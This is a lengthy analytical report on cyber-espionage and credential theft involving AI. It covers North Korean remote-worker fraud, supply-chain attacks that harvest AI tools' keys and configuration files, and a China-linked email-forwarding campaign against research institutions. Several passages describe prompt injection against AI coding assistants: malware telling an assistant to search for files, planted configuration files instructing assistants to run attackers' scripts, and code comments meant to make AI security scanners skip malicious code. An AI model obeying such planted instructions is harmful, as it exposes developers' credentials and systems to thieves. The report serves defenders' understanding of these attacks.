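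The charges in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Kejia Wang* describe how this worked. One conspirator used a commercial background-check service to look up more than 700 Americans. Others forged identity documents with stolen names and the workers' photographs, and invented CVs to suit particular vacancies. When a company hired one of these applicants, it posted a laptop to an American address, where a paid helper connected it so that the worker could control it from abroad. The worker then appeared to the company to be working from home in the United States. In January 2023 a Californian software firm hired one such worker as a full-time engineer under the name of a real American, "Thomas H." According to the Justice Department's (2025) indictment of the other defendants, one helper was on active duty in the US military and held a Secret clearance.

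One victim was a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment and technologies. Between about 19 January and 2 April 2024, an overseas member of the conspiracy remotely accessed the contractor's laptop and computer files without permission. Some files were marked as controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which restrict the export of American military technology.

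The indictment also accuses the overseas actor of stealing sensitive documents and computer files, many of them about controlled military technology. These may not have included AI material. The indictment's summary of the theft calls the victim a defence contractor and does not mention AI. The department's announcements describe the company's products, but say only that the files contained "technical data and other information". That data could easily include designs for the company's AI products, but it could just as well concern its other equipment.

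The two American organisers, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit wire fraud and to launder money, and Kejia Wang also pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit identity theft. Kejia Wang was sentenced to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang to 92 months, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, published in April 2026. Unlike in Linwei Ding's case, there was no trial, so no jury examined the evidence about the contractor's files. The other eight defendants were still at large.

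The scheme's main purpose was to earn money, and it brought North Korea more than $5 million. In a separate case announced the same day, prosecutors accused North Koreans hired by two cryptocurrency businesses of stealing more than $900,000 in virtual currency. The FBI has also warned that such workers steal their employers' data and use it for extortion. CrowdStrike considers money the primary motive of FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, its name for a North Korean group that places workers this way.

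The contractor's files fit that motive less well. Export-controlled military data is useful to a government with a weapons programme, and according to the court papers, the conspirators looked for vacancies at cleared defence contractors, among other employers. In its report on the sentencing, CyberScoop quoted a warning that these workers are "not limited to revenue generation" and can use their access for other purposes when told to. That description of the risk seems right, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told this worker to take the files.

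### CrowdStrike's figures for the technology sector

CrowdStrike's study covers attacks on technology companies from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026. Its three main percentages are easy to misread because each is a share of a different total. Two concern "hands-on-keyboard" operations, in which a person works inside the victim's systems instead of leaving malware to run by itself.

| Share | Attackers | Share of what, within the technology sector |
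|---|---|---|
| More than 58% | All China-linked groups | State-sponsored targeted intrusions |
| 47% | FAMOUS CHOLLIMA | State-sponsored hands-on-keyboard operations |
| 65% | Criminal groups | All hands-on-keyboard operations |

The first two percentages add up to more than 100, so they cannot be shares of the same total. CrowdStrike did not explain in its blog post or press release how a "targeted intrusion" differs from a state-sponsored hands-on-keyboard operation. CrowdStrike may leave fraudulent hiring out of the first category, which would raise China's share.

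The other figures do limit how much of the hands-on activity could have come from China. If criminals carried out 65% of these operations, states carried out at most 35%. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA accounted for 47% of the state share, or about 16% of the total, which leaves at most 19% for Chinese groups and every other government's hackers combined. By CrowdStrike's figures, criminals carried out most hands-on attacks, but eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) opened with the 58% figure, and a reader could easily have concluded that most attacks on technology companies came from China.

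Such counts miss much of the espionage, so the true Chinese share may well be higher. Extortion is far more visible. In the same period, gangs named 572 technology organisations on the sites where they threaten to publish stolen data. Mandiant's 2025 investigations give some independent support to CrowdStrike's claim that technology is the most targeted sector. High technology came first in them, at 17%, but its lead over finance, at 14.6%, was small, and five in six of the intrusions were in other industries.

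### Whether the intruders were after AI

CrowdStrike made a stronger claim about AI in its press release than in its blog post. The press release was titled "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build", and in it Adam Meyers, the company's head of counter adversary operations, called AI capabilities "the prize adversaries are after". In the blog post, CrowdStrike inferred that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" because China wants technological self-sufficiency and an advantage in important new technologies.

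The blog post's version is reasonable, but it is inferred from China's policy, which is the weakest grade of evidence. The press release's statement that China steals AI capabilities needs stronger evidence, because it implies that thefts have happened. Neither announcement identifies a company that lost a model, a training method or any other AI file to a Chinese group. For the largest theft of development work in the blog post, CrowdStrike reports only a criminal gang's claim to have copied 570 gigabytes from a software company's private code repositories.

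The Chinese groups' known behaviour also suggests other aims. SUNRISE PANDA targeted the mail systems of technology companies in East and Southeast Asia, which CrowdStrike thought might give it access to government communications. Several groups sought access to the systems of technology companies' customers. BRICKSTORM's operators broke into legal firms and outsourcing companies, which are unlikely to hold frontier models. A technology company is worth breaking into even if it does no AI work, because many other organisations trust its software and store their data with it.

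Still, some of the thefts probably included AI material. By 2025 many technology companies were building AI into their products, and an intruder who downloads whole repositories or reads developers' mail will also get any AI material they contain. Its presence among the stolen files would not show that the group had come for it. eWeek presented the study alongside an April 2026 White House memo that accused China-based entities of copying American models on an industrial scale, but the memo was about distillation, not intrusion.

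The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of advanced AI, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It gave examples of other breaches at leading AI companies, including the intrusion into Microsoft's email. The finding does not rule out thefts that a victim suspects but cannot prove, thefts that a victim has kept quiet, or thefts of anything other than weights. The report also cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

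In March 2026 Mandiant similarly wrote that its clients' most pressing problems were "rarely" AI-specific attacks such as model theft, and much more often poor governance and neglected basic security. This finding is a good guide for most organisations but is less informative about the handful of AI laboratories, because most of Mandiant's clients do not train models.

If intruders stay hidden for a year and the logs cover three months, the lack of a proven theft may reflect only a lack of records. How much this matters depends on what the thief is supposed to have taken. Copying out a frontier model's weights is slow and produces a lot of traffic, so a developer has at least a fair chance of noticing. Years without a confirmed case are therefore some evidence that such thefts are rare. But an intruder can send out a page of research notes in an ordinary email, or read it on the screen and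 copy nothing. For documents of that kind, the absence of known thefts is almost no evidence that thefts are rare.

The reply also does not support the press release. Missing logs leave it uncertain what happened, and they are no more evidence of stolen AI research than of stolen contracts or a year spent reading email. The claim that China took AI capabilities in these intrusions still needs a specific case to support it.

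Better logs would help investigators find an intrusion that targets AI files only if companies also knew where those files were. In its assessments of clients' AI projects, Mandiant found that clients generally had no registers of their applications or the systems those applications depended on. It also found business units running AI tools that their security teams had never approved. An investigator at such a company could recover a complete list of the servers an intruder had accessed and still be unable to tell which held a model.

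## Malicious packages and the theft of AI tools' configuration files, 2025 to 2026

A coding assistant can read a developer's files, run commands and edit programs. It needs settings and access keys, which developers often keep in unencrypted text files on their computers. During 2025 and 2026, criminals began collecting these files in bulk. They tampered with free software that developers install, and they infected computers with infostealers, malware that gathers secrets and files and sends them to its operator.

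### What the files hold

Developers store keys in plain text because it is a quick way to get a tool working. They create a key on an AI provider's website and paste it into the settings file of an agent such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that carries out tasks on the user's computer. Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, recommends giving the program only short-lived credentials and keeping the secret that renews them in the computer's password store.

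Assistants are not the only AI software with such files. A model gateway passes a company's requests to several providers' models, so it may hold a key for each of them. A connector that lets an assistant search a database needs the database's password. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that frontier models themselves were still highly resistant to direct attack, but that the libraries, connectors and skill files around them could be vulnerable. (A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that prepares an agent for a particular job.)

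The entries below are from an invented file for an assistant at an imaginary travel agency.

| Entry | Invented content | What a thief would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider's key | EXAMPLE-KEY | Use of the provider's models at the agency's expense |
| Routing rule | Short questions go to the small model, itineraries to the large one | A view of which models the agency uses and how it limits costs |
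| Gateway address | models.travel.example | The location of an internal server, but no access to it |
| Booking database | Username "assistant", password "EXAMPLE-ONLY" | Customers' bookings, if the thief can reach the database |
| Standing instructions | Check the fare rules before promising a refund | Part of the design of the agency's product |
| Permissions | May run tests without asking | Knowledge of what the assistant does without approval |

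The provider's key is the easiest of these to sell, because it will usually work from any computer unless the agency has limited it to certain network addresses. A thief could do more damage to the agency with the booking password, but it may not work from outside the agency's network. The instructions and the routing rule do not give access to any system.

### Nx and Shai-Hulud, 2025

In August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building JavaScript programs, in an attack that researchers call S1ngularity. The malware collected developers' secrets, and if it found an AI coding assistant on the computer, it instructed the assistant to search for files worth taking. The attacker was mostly after the secrets that developers had kept on their machines for years.

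In September a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through more than 180 packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. It stole developers' credentials and used them to infect the packages those developers maintained. According to Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026), the worm also posted the stolen secrets in public repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting service, and made victims' private repositories public. Anyone could have copied the secrets, so identifying the worm's author would not establish who has them now.

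Many reports, including Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026), attribute Shai-Hulud to TeamPCP, the criminal group that Google labels UNC6780. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, says there are "absolutely no indications" that the group carried out either S1ngularity or the original Shai-Hulud attack, and that the confusion arose because TeamPCP later cloned the worm. Eriksen's account seems safer because it explains why the same code appears in both sets of attacks, so the 2025 attacks have no known author.

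The code has since become an even weaker clue. On 12 May 2026 the malware-research group vx-underground reported that TeamPCP had released its version of the worm for anyone to use. Copycat variants had already appeared by the time VentureBeat covered the release.

### Infostealers turn to assistants' files

Infostealers have long taken information from browsers, especially saved passwords and session tokens, the data that keeps a user logged in. A thief who loads a stolen token into a browser may be able to get into the account without the password or the second login step.

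Kasada, which sells protection against automated attacks, reported in its review of the first quarter of 2026 that some infostealers were written specifically to steal AI agents' configuration files. Google described the same change in September. Mitchell reports that some operators had moved beyond browser profiles to coding assistants' files, which may contain plaintext keys and model routing settings. Okta found that newer infostealers have explicit rules for recognising Anthropic-style or OpenAI-style keys and for finding the places where AI tools usually store their settings.

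Okta also examined 7 gigabytes of infostealer data from 5,871 computers in 162 countries. Someone had released the data for free on Telegram on 2 August 2026, as sellers do to attract subscribers. One of the computers, in Israel, belonged to someone who had downloaded a doctored copy of the strategy game *Hearts of Iron IV*.

| Provider | Session tokens | Not yet expired on 2 August | Computers |
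|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Cursor (a coding assistant) | 32 | 16 | 26 |

Anthropic session tokens were taken from about 7% of the infected computers. Okta concluded that most of the computers had yielded AI-related session tokens, but that is true only if one counts Google's tokens. Anthropic's tokens are a better measure of AI accounts, because Google's log a user in to every Google service, including email, and most people have them for reasons unrelated to AI.

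The data contained only 24 working API keys for AI services, compared with thousands of live session tokens. This suggests that the browser was still by far the richer source of credentials. The count may understate the trade in keys, however, because sellers have little reason to give away their best material, and most people who download hacked games are probably not developers with API keys in their settings files.

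### Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026

TeamPCP appeared in late 2025. Krebs on Security quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg's description of the group's usual cycle of attacks. The hackers get into a network where programmers are developing a free tool and add malware to the tool. When other programmers install it, the malware steals their credentials. The hackers then use those credentials to tamper with the tools that these programmers publish.

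In spring 2026 this cycle reached AI software through a security product. The group compromised Trivy, which checks software for known flaws, and used what it stole to attack KICS, a scanner from the company Checkmarx. The infected Trivy also ran inside the automated system that builds LiteLLM, a gateway that connects programs to many companies' AI models. It captured a token that let the hackers publish under LiteLLM's name, according to Xakep's *В Австралии арестовали двух участников хак-группы TeamPCP* (2026), a Russian account of the case.

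The first malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the main public library of Python code, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and a second soon followed. Both stayed up for about 40 minutes until PyPI quarantined them. LiteLLM's two leaders, Dholakia and Jaff, told customers in *Security Townhall Updates* that both versions had been deleted by 16:00. The next day, Schaumann (2026) warned a security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* that at least one version contained code to steal credentials and install a backdoor.

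Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made package for servers did not receive the new releases, because that package specifies the exact version of every component, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Computer Crime Research Center's *Australian Police Arrest Two Alleged Members of TeamPCP Hacking Group* reports that GitHub and other platforms have since introduced short delays before newly published updates install automatically. A one-hour delay would have stopped automatic installation of these two versions.

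The estimates of the damage are hard to reconcile. The security companies CloudSEK and Hudson Rock calculated that the malware took secrets from 434,000 automated build pipelines during those 40 minutes, according to Xakep. Computer Crime Research Center reports, without naming its source, that more than 2,500 organisations had their cloud keys exposed. The Australian Federal Police estimate that TeamPCP's whole campaign hit more than 1,000 organisations and took over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data.

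The three figures measure different things, and one company can run thousands of pipelines. But 434,000 pipelines in 40 minutes is about 180 a second. If each exposed even two secrets, this one theft would have yielded far more credentials than the police attribute to the entire campaign. The police numbers are minimums, so they do not disprove the higher estimate, but they are a safer basis for saying how much the group took.

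The LiteLLM compromise is the best-known attack on AI software from this period, but it used malware that was not designed for AI. Google told The Hacker News that in March and April TeamPCP was using Sandclock, a program that collected cloud and developer credentials and looked for cryptocurrency wallets (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). Sandclock had none of the techniques aimed at AI assistants that the group adopted later. It may still have captured AI keys from LiteLLM's users, because users of a gateway keep those keys beside their other secrets. In May Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that the incident "could lead to considerable exposure of AI API secrets", a statement about access rather than the number of keys stolen.

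### Mercor

Mercor, which recruits specialists to write and grade training material for AI developers, acknowledged that it was among the companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise. A gang using the name Lapsus$ claimed to have taken a large quantity of Mercor's data, including source code.

Such a supplier may hold the tasks it sets, the answers its specialists write and the criteria they use to grade a model's work. A rival developer would find these valuable because they can reveal what a laboratory is trying to teach its models.

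Mercor acknowledged the intrusion but did not confirm what the gang said it had, so the intrusion is better established than the theft of any particular training material. The name Lapsus$ does not show that the gang is connected to the people who stole from Nvidia in 2022, because anyone can use the name.

### Dustmaker

In April 2026 TeamPCP began using a new program, Dustmaker, which runs on several operating systems and is designed for build systems, the servers that automatically test and publish a company's software. These servers need powerful credentials to do this work. Dustmaker takes tokens from the memory of the machines that run such jobs on GitHub. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the group can use these tokens to publish altered packages that pass automated checks of whether a package is trustworthy. The altered packages pass because they come from the project's own build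 system, which is what the checks establish.

Dustmaker also hides files in the folders where AI coding assistants keep project settings. Developers rarely read these folders, and the assistants often change them, so an extra file attracts little attention. Some of the planted files run a command when the developer opens or builds the project. Others are configuration files with instructions meant to make the assistant run the attackers' script.

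The group also tried to deceive AI-based security scanners. It put text in the comments of its JavaScript code to make the scanners fail or skip the malicious part. Google described the attempt in a report, but press accounts of the report don't include a success rate.

An assistant's configuration file is thus a way into a computer as well as something to steal, and other attackers had already used it that way. In February 2026 researchers at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, reported malicious packages posing as OpenClaw skills. OpenClaw later arranged for VirusTotal to scan everything in its public collection. In June a worm called Hades spread by a similar route. In *Your agents answer to Hades*, a report for the security company Pillar, Fogel (2026) found that the worm needed only one stolen GitHub token to add assistants' configuration files to every repository the token's owner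 could change. A programmer who opened one of these repositories in Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or the editor VS Code could set off the malware without installing anything. The worm reached 73 of Microsoft's repositories that month. Fogel places Hades in the Shai-Hulud family, whose code was public by then.

Malware can read an AI assistant's settings as well as plant them. In May, someone published a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension that adds Nx's tools to VS Code. It was available for about 18 minutes in Microsoft's marketplace and 36 minutes in another, according to VPN Central's *Attackers Abuse Trusted Developer Tools to Steal Source Code and Secrets*. According to the blog AnIntent, the security company StepSecurity found that the malware read the settings file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and thought it might be the first supply-chain attack designed to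 collect such an assistant's credentials.

The blog adds that a stolen Claude Code token gives the thief the access of a GitHub token plus every permission the developer has granted to the assistant. That seems overstated, because permission to run commands applies to the assistant on the developer's own computer. A thief who copies the settings can see that permission but doesn't gain it. The thief does get any working key or password in the file, which may still be serious.

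Revoking stolen keys is normally the first step, but VentureBeat warned that part of the worm released in May becomes destructive when the victim revokes its tokens. Victims were advised to isolate an infected machine and copy its disk before revoking the tokens.

### The Recon server and the market for AI accounts

A system called Recon checked which stolen credentials still worked and searched for weaknesses to exploit. It ran on the server where Google found more than 23,800 harvested secrets, and that server was open to the internet. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), the exposed files included the thieves' notes on vulnerability research and their AI configuration files, which contained written instructions for agents.

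Soon after Google found the server, the server's operators turned the open folder into a dashboard for sorting and testing the secrets. Google's published total of 23,800 does not separate keys for AI services from keys for cloud services, so it is not a count of stolen AI accounts. Help Net Security does not name the operators, so there is no basis for adding the total to TeamPCP's thefts.

Besides selling AI credentials to other criminals, TeamPCP works with ransomware and extortion gangs, which can use a stolen password to get into the company it came from. TeamPCP can therefore make money twice from the same credentials, from buyers who want free use of a model and from gangs that want the victim's data.

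Google found that average underground prices for AI-related accounts more than doubled in 2026. Mitchell lists Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin among those in demand. Higher demand is a likelier explanation for the increase than more thefts, since the legitimate services have become more expensive and more useful, while a larger supply of stolen accounts would, if anything, push prices down. It is hard to tell how large this trade is without the actual prices.

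Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found sellers offering AI access at discounts of 70% to 90%. Their supply came from hijacked accounts and from accounts opened under false pretences to collect free credits. Much of this cheap access is not stolen from anybody's computer. One service, Poison Claude, resold access to Anthropic's models by hoarding $100 welcome credits from Amazon's cloud business, and a configuration error revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. Okta logged more than 105,000 attempts to open trial accounts at an AI video company in one month, from 251 internet addresses.

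Some customers want the service at a lower price, and Kirk thinks it highly probable that others are in China, where the leading American models are unavailable. State-affiliated groups also want accounts that cannot be traced to them. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw UNC5673, a China-linked group that targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, use a tool that pools several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind one address. Google did not report that these accounts were stolen.

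A stolen account is particularly useful for hiding an attacker's identity, because the AI provider's records lead investigators to the victim. The victim may learn of the theft only from the bill, which can be very large in LLMjacking cases.

### The arrests in Australia

On 26 August 2026, Australian police working with the FBI arrested two men in Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, and accused them of belonging to TeamPCP. The investigation began in April, after several security companies reported the group. The younger man faces eight charges, including dealing with proceeds of crime worth $100,000 or more and refusing to hand over device passwords. The older man faces six. Police allege that both were "principal participants" and received cryptocurrency for their work (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). A court hearing was set for 18 September.

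These are allegations, but they are based on more than similarities between pieces of malware. Krebs on Security had identified the younger man in June and had been in contact with him since. Xakep lists some of the mistakes that revealed his identity, such as using the same messaging IDs on several hacking forums.

Eriksen described the group as "not especially sophisticated" and thought its strength was in quickly using techniques that others had published. If he is right, the arrests may slow TeamPCP but do little to stop the method from being used. The group's worm is public, and the Computer Crime Research Center describes the group as a loose network that has held contests to recruit new members, rewarding whoever compromises the most widely used packages.

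The arrests may reveal more about what the group stole than outsiders can usually infer from a gang's malware and boasts. Police seized a large amount of data that they believe the group stole, and were still examining it in late August. If the case comes to trial, prosecutors may have to describe the files, as they did with Linwei Ding's documents.

### Stolen for the keys or for the design

A thief might take a configuration file to use the keys in it, or to study its prompts, routing rules and tool settings and learn how someone built an AI product. An infostealer copies the whole file in either case, so the two motives are easy to confuse. The motive is easier to infer from what the thieves search for and what they do with the files afterwards.

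What the tools look for and what sellers advertise both suggest that the thieves want keys and other credentials. Okta found infostealers with rules for recognising the format of an API key, and software that lets criminals pick AI session tokens out of large collections of stolen data. The Recon dashboard tested whether secrets worked. Almost everything on Trend Micro's list of what TeamPCP's malware looked for gives access to something: GitHub and npm tokens, cloud and database credentials, and cryptocurrency wallets. The exception is the files that describe how a company sets up its servers, and even those often contain passwords. The sellers advertise accounts and access, and Google's price figures are also for accounts.

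Some attackers appear to be interested in the content of what they steal. Kasada reported campaigns designed to collect people's prompts and models' answers, but it is not clear whether the collectors wanted product designs or only personal and company secrets that users had typed in. Extortion gangs have also stolen prompts and skills, though they do not need to understand what they take. The Mercor case would be the strongest example of stolen design knowledge if the gang's account of what it stole were confirmed.

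None of these cases shows a state-affiliated group stealing configuration files to copy an AI system. A government could buy the credentials that criminals collect, and the purchase would be hard to detect, but there is no public evidence that this has happened.

Stolen keys can still give thieves access to a company's designs. In May 2026 GitHub confirmed that thieves had stolen 3,800 repositories after getting in through a poisoned VS Code extension, VentureBeat reported. A developer's settings file may contain little of value besides an access token, but whoever buys that token may be able to download the company's source code. In the company's logs, those downloads may look like the developer's ordinary work.

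## The UNC6508 campaign against medical, academic and military research, 2023 to 2026

UNC6508, a China-linked group, also relied on stolen passwords, but it used them to spy instead of selling them. From September 2023 it broke into research institutions in the United States and Canada, and at one of them it arranged to receive copies of all email on certain subjects, including AI. This is the clearest public case of a state-affiliated group that, by Google's account, specifically sought proprietary AI research, though it is much less clear whether the group got any.

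Google published its findings on 15 June 2026. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) lists the targets as leading hospitals, academic centres, military health institutions, professional associations and health regulators, without naming any. It describes one break-in at a medical research university step by step.

### Getting in and staying in

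The group entered the university through an internet-facing REDCap server. Google could not confirm how, but the group was probing for old versions of REDCap, and these are the most likely way in because REDCap lets administrators keep them running alongside the current one. According to CyberScoop, REDCap's makers issued several patches during 2023 for critical flaws that would let an attacker run code on a server remotely. An administrator could have installed every patch and still left a vulnerable old version in place.

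Once on the server, the group looked for the database passwords and installed a small program for uploading files. Three months later it added INFINITERED, malware written for REDCap that hid inside REDCap's files. INFINITERED recorded people's usernames and passwords as they logged in and stored them in REDCap's database until the group collected them. It also gave the group a backdoor for running commands, querying the database and copying files. When an administrator upgraded REDCap, the malware inserted itself into the new version.

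Google observed activity at the university until November 2025, about 26 months after the break-in. The dwell time may have been shorter, because Whitsell and colleagues did not give the date of discovery and wrote only that the group had gone undetected for more than a year. UT Austin RSOC's *A hidden hand in the research lab*, an account from a university security centre, describes the period from September 2023 to November 2025 as "more than 14 months", which is true but understates it by about a year. Even 14 months would exceed the 393-day average for the BRICKSTORM intrusions.

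### From the survey server to the mail system

More than a year after the break-in, the group used passwords captured from REDCap to log in to an administrator account on the university's wider network. Whitsell and colleagues called these credentials "overlapping", which suggests somebody used the same password for both REDCap and the administrator account. The REDCap server was valuable to the group largely because people with more important accounts typed their passwords into it.

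The group tried to make its logins look ordinary by sending its traffic through an obfuscation network, a collection of hijacked routers, home internet connections and rented servers that hides where a connection comes from. It used only American internet addresses to access the administrator account and the Gmail account that received the stolen messages. It got the Gmail account from a service that creates accounts in bulk and used it only to receive those messages.

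As administrator, the group could change how the university handled its mail. Organisations use content compliance rules to manage messages that contain particular words or patterns, for example to stop confidential records from being emailed out. UNC6508 created a rule called "Patroit", apparently a misspelling of "patriot", that checked sent and received messages and blind-copied every match to the Gmail account. By default, such a rule applies to every user in a given unit of the organisation.

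Google had not seen a China-linked group steal mail this way before. *A built-in Google Workspace feature became a Chinese espionage group's favourite exfiltration tool* (Constantin, 2026) identified the mail system as Google Workspace, while Whitsell and colleagues said only that many cloud-based office suites offer such rules. Google also hosted the account that received the stolen mail, and disabled it after discovering the scheme.

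The forwarding rule is useful to a spy because the stolen messages leave through the victim's normal mail service, so anyone monitoring the network for unusual transfers is unlikely to notice them. The rule also covers messages from colleagues elsewhere, including at institutions the group never entered, and it stays in place after the administrator's password is changed. In *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, Ticong (2026) advises victims to check separately for unfamiliar forwarding rules and other settings an intruder may have left behind.

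The group may also have collected material in ways other than the mail rule. Google listed searching stored files and email for strategic keywords among the group's techniques, but did not report what those searches found. The backdoor could copy research data from the REDCap server, but there is no public finding that the group did so. Google also listed reading configuration files for passwords, but did not connect these files with AI systems.

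The Straits Times reported that the hackers had spent more than a year secretly stealing data. In Google's account of the university intrusion, they are known to have stolen only passwords during the first year, and the mail rule came later.

Google has not explained how it first detected the group. Its analysts found INFINITERED at several organisations, warned them, and disrupted the servers and accounts the group was using. They think the known victims are probably "only a fraction" of the total, according to CyberScoop. This seems a reasonable guess, because the group went undetected for a long time and its search terms covered far more than medicine.

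### What the group searched for

Google's report and SecurityWeek list the subjects that the mail rule's terms covered:

- national security and military strategy, including the operations of the US command for the Indo-Pacific
- military command units and naval assets
- defence technology, drones and other uncrewed vehicles
- offensive cyber programmes
- artificial intelligence
- diplomatic and government bodies
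- medical research facilities and chikungunya, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes
- the work email addresses and phone numbers of people in these fields

Most of the terms concerned defence and technology, which is odd for a rule at a medical university, and Whitsell and colleagues remarked that the medical terms stood out. Google took this as a possible sign that the group also had targets outside medicine. The operators may also have used the same list at every organisation they broke into. If so, the AI terms show that the group wanted AI material in general, but not that it expected to find any at this university.

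Several terms were misspelled, which suggests that someone maintained the list by hand. The list included chikungunya, which may help to date it, because an outbreak of the disease began in Guangdong, China, in July 2025. If the outbreak prompted the entry, someone was still adjusting the search 22 months after the break-in.

Google's descriptions differ on how much AI mattered to the group. The full title of the June report lists artificial intelligence first among the kinds of research the group was pursuing, but the text includes it as one of several subjects, with no special priority. Whitsell told Cybersecurity Dive that the group's aims included medical research, American defence strategy and advanced technology. His examples of advanced technology were autonomous defence and uncrewed vehicles, which may use AI, but he did not name AI research as a separate aim.

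Press accounts of Google's September tracker gave AI research more prominence. ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli news report, described the group as continuing to focus on stealing intellectual property and AI research. Google may have learned more over the summer, but the article mentions no newly discovered theft. The tracker is a report about AI, so Google had good reason to single out the AI part of a broader campaign. The June list is the better guide to the group's priorities. AI is one of many interests on it, and defence takes up far more space.

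### Running a model on the victims' computers

The one new finding in the September tracker was that Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen suspected UNC6508 hackers install open-weight models in cloud systems they had broken into. The hackers brought the models with them and ran them on the victims' machines, so this was not a theft of weights.

One benefit to UNC6508 was free computing power. Help Net Security quotes Google's analysts as calling the cost of premium models and powerful computers "one of the primary barriers" for attackers who want to use AI. In April a criminal attacker avoided that cost in the same way, using an exposed GitHub token to start expensive graphics processors at a victim's expense, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). A government-backed group can presumably afford to rent computers, so the saving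 may have mattered less to UNC6508 than the secrecy.

A company that offers a model through an API can monitor prompts and close the accounts of people who misuse it. Google did this to another China-linked espionage group, which had been using Gemini to design an automated penetration-testing system, which probes networks for weaknesses. A hacker who runs an open-weight model on a victim's machine sends no prompts to an AI company. Ticong points out that detection then depends more on the victim's own cloud security. A hospital or university would have to notice an unfamiliar program among those it normally runs.

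None of the press accounts explains what the group used the models for. An obvious use would be sorting stolen mail without sending it to an outside service, but this is speculation. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* quotes Google as finding that the group was still learning how to set up AI tools and was "researching vulnerabilities in AI models themselves". The group might have been preparing to attack victims' AI systems, or looking for ways to get models to answer requests they would normally refuse.

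Ticong connects the use of open-weight models with the group's interest in AI research. The connection is weak, because hackers of every kind now use AI to save work, and most have no interest in how to build it. The attribution to UNC6508 is also less certain than for the university break-in. SiliconANGLE and Ticong kept Google's word "suspected", while Gizmodo and ynet presented UNC6508's role as established.

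### What Google saw and what it inferred

Google's evidence about the group's methods is strong. Its analysts analyzed the malware, found the mail rule and identified the account it was set to forward messages to. They also reported that the rule had forwarded matching messages to that account, so the email theft counts as confirmed exfiltration. They did not publish how many messages the group received or what the messages were about.

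The AI terms are still better evidence of intent than anything in the earlier Chinese cases, because here the operators wrote down what they were looking for. Proofpoint had to infer what SweetSpecter wanted from the jobs of fewer than ten recipients, and CrowdStrike based its argument on China's industrial policy. But a search term shows only that the operators would have taken a message about AI if they had found one. They probably did find some, since many people at a large medical university use AI in their research, but no one outside the investigation can confirm it.

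Google did not report that the group took a trained model, weights or an AI configuration file. A large model's files are far too big to email, so the mail rule would have been a poor way to steal weights. It was much better suited to stealing research plans, unpublished drafts and grant applications. A spy would also want these most from a university, because academics publish much of their finished work.

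Google attributes the intrusions to a single group, UNC6508, "with high confidence", based on shared infrastructure, the repeated use of INFINITERED on REDCap servers and the choice of targets. Whitsell and colleagues call UNC6508 a China-nexus group whose priorities match those of past Chinese state espionage, but they do not say how confident they are in the link to China, and they name no ministry or military unit.

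The attribution to China is based largely on what the group was looking for. An interest in American forces in the Indo-Pacific would suit China, and the chikungunya entry slightly strengthens the case because it may be connected to an outbreak in China. The use of an obfuscation network also fits, since Chinese groups now often use such networks, but other hackers can use them too. A link to China seems likely, though the reasoning is partly circular.

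As far as is known, China has not publicly responded to these specific findings. Its embassy in Washington did not immediately reply when Reuters asked for comment in June, and Reuters printed only Beijing's usual denial.

### Why universities and hospitals are easier to enter

Google (2026) said in February 2026 that it had not observed any direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threat groups, which are skilled and patient hackers who often work for states. By then UNC6508 had spent two years inside a medical university. Google may have missed such attacks, and nobody has measured how much harder AI companies are to break into. But the details of this campaign suggest why a group interested in AI research might start with a university or hospital.

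A survey server has to be open to the internet so that patients and outside researchers can reach it. A university runs many studies at once, and a team in the middle of a long one has good reason to keep the version of REDCap it started with, which is easy because REDCap supports old versions. REDCap is also common throughout North American medical research, so a group that learns to break into one institution's server can try the same method at many others.

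The other weakness was that some passwords worked for both a survey tool and the administration of a whole network. Google advised using different credentials for different systems and requiring a second login step for administrators. AI companies can make this mistake too. The OpenAI forum breach showed that hackers may be able to reach a leading developer's internal discussions even when they can't reach its models. Universities and hospitals are probably much easier to gain a foothold in than AI companies, but the difference may be smaller for documents than for weights.

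Hospitals also hold information that a foreign government would want. In June 2026, shortly before Google published its findings, the American Hospital Association warned its members about Chinese intelligence officers who pose as consultants or recruiters to obtain confidential information (AHA, 2026). Its security adviser, John Riggi, noted that many people in health care have or used to have access to classified information, and that many hospitals carry out sensitive research with public money. One break-in at a military health institution could give a spy both medical and defence material.

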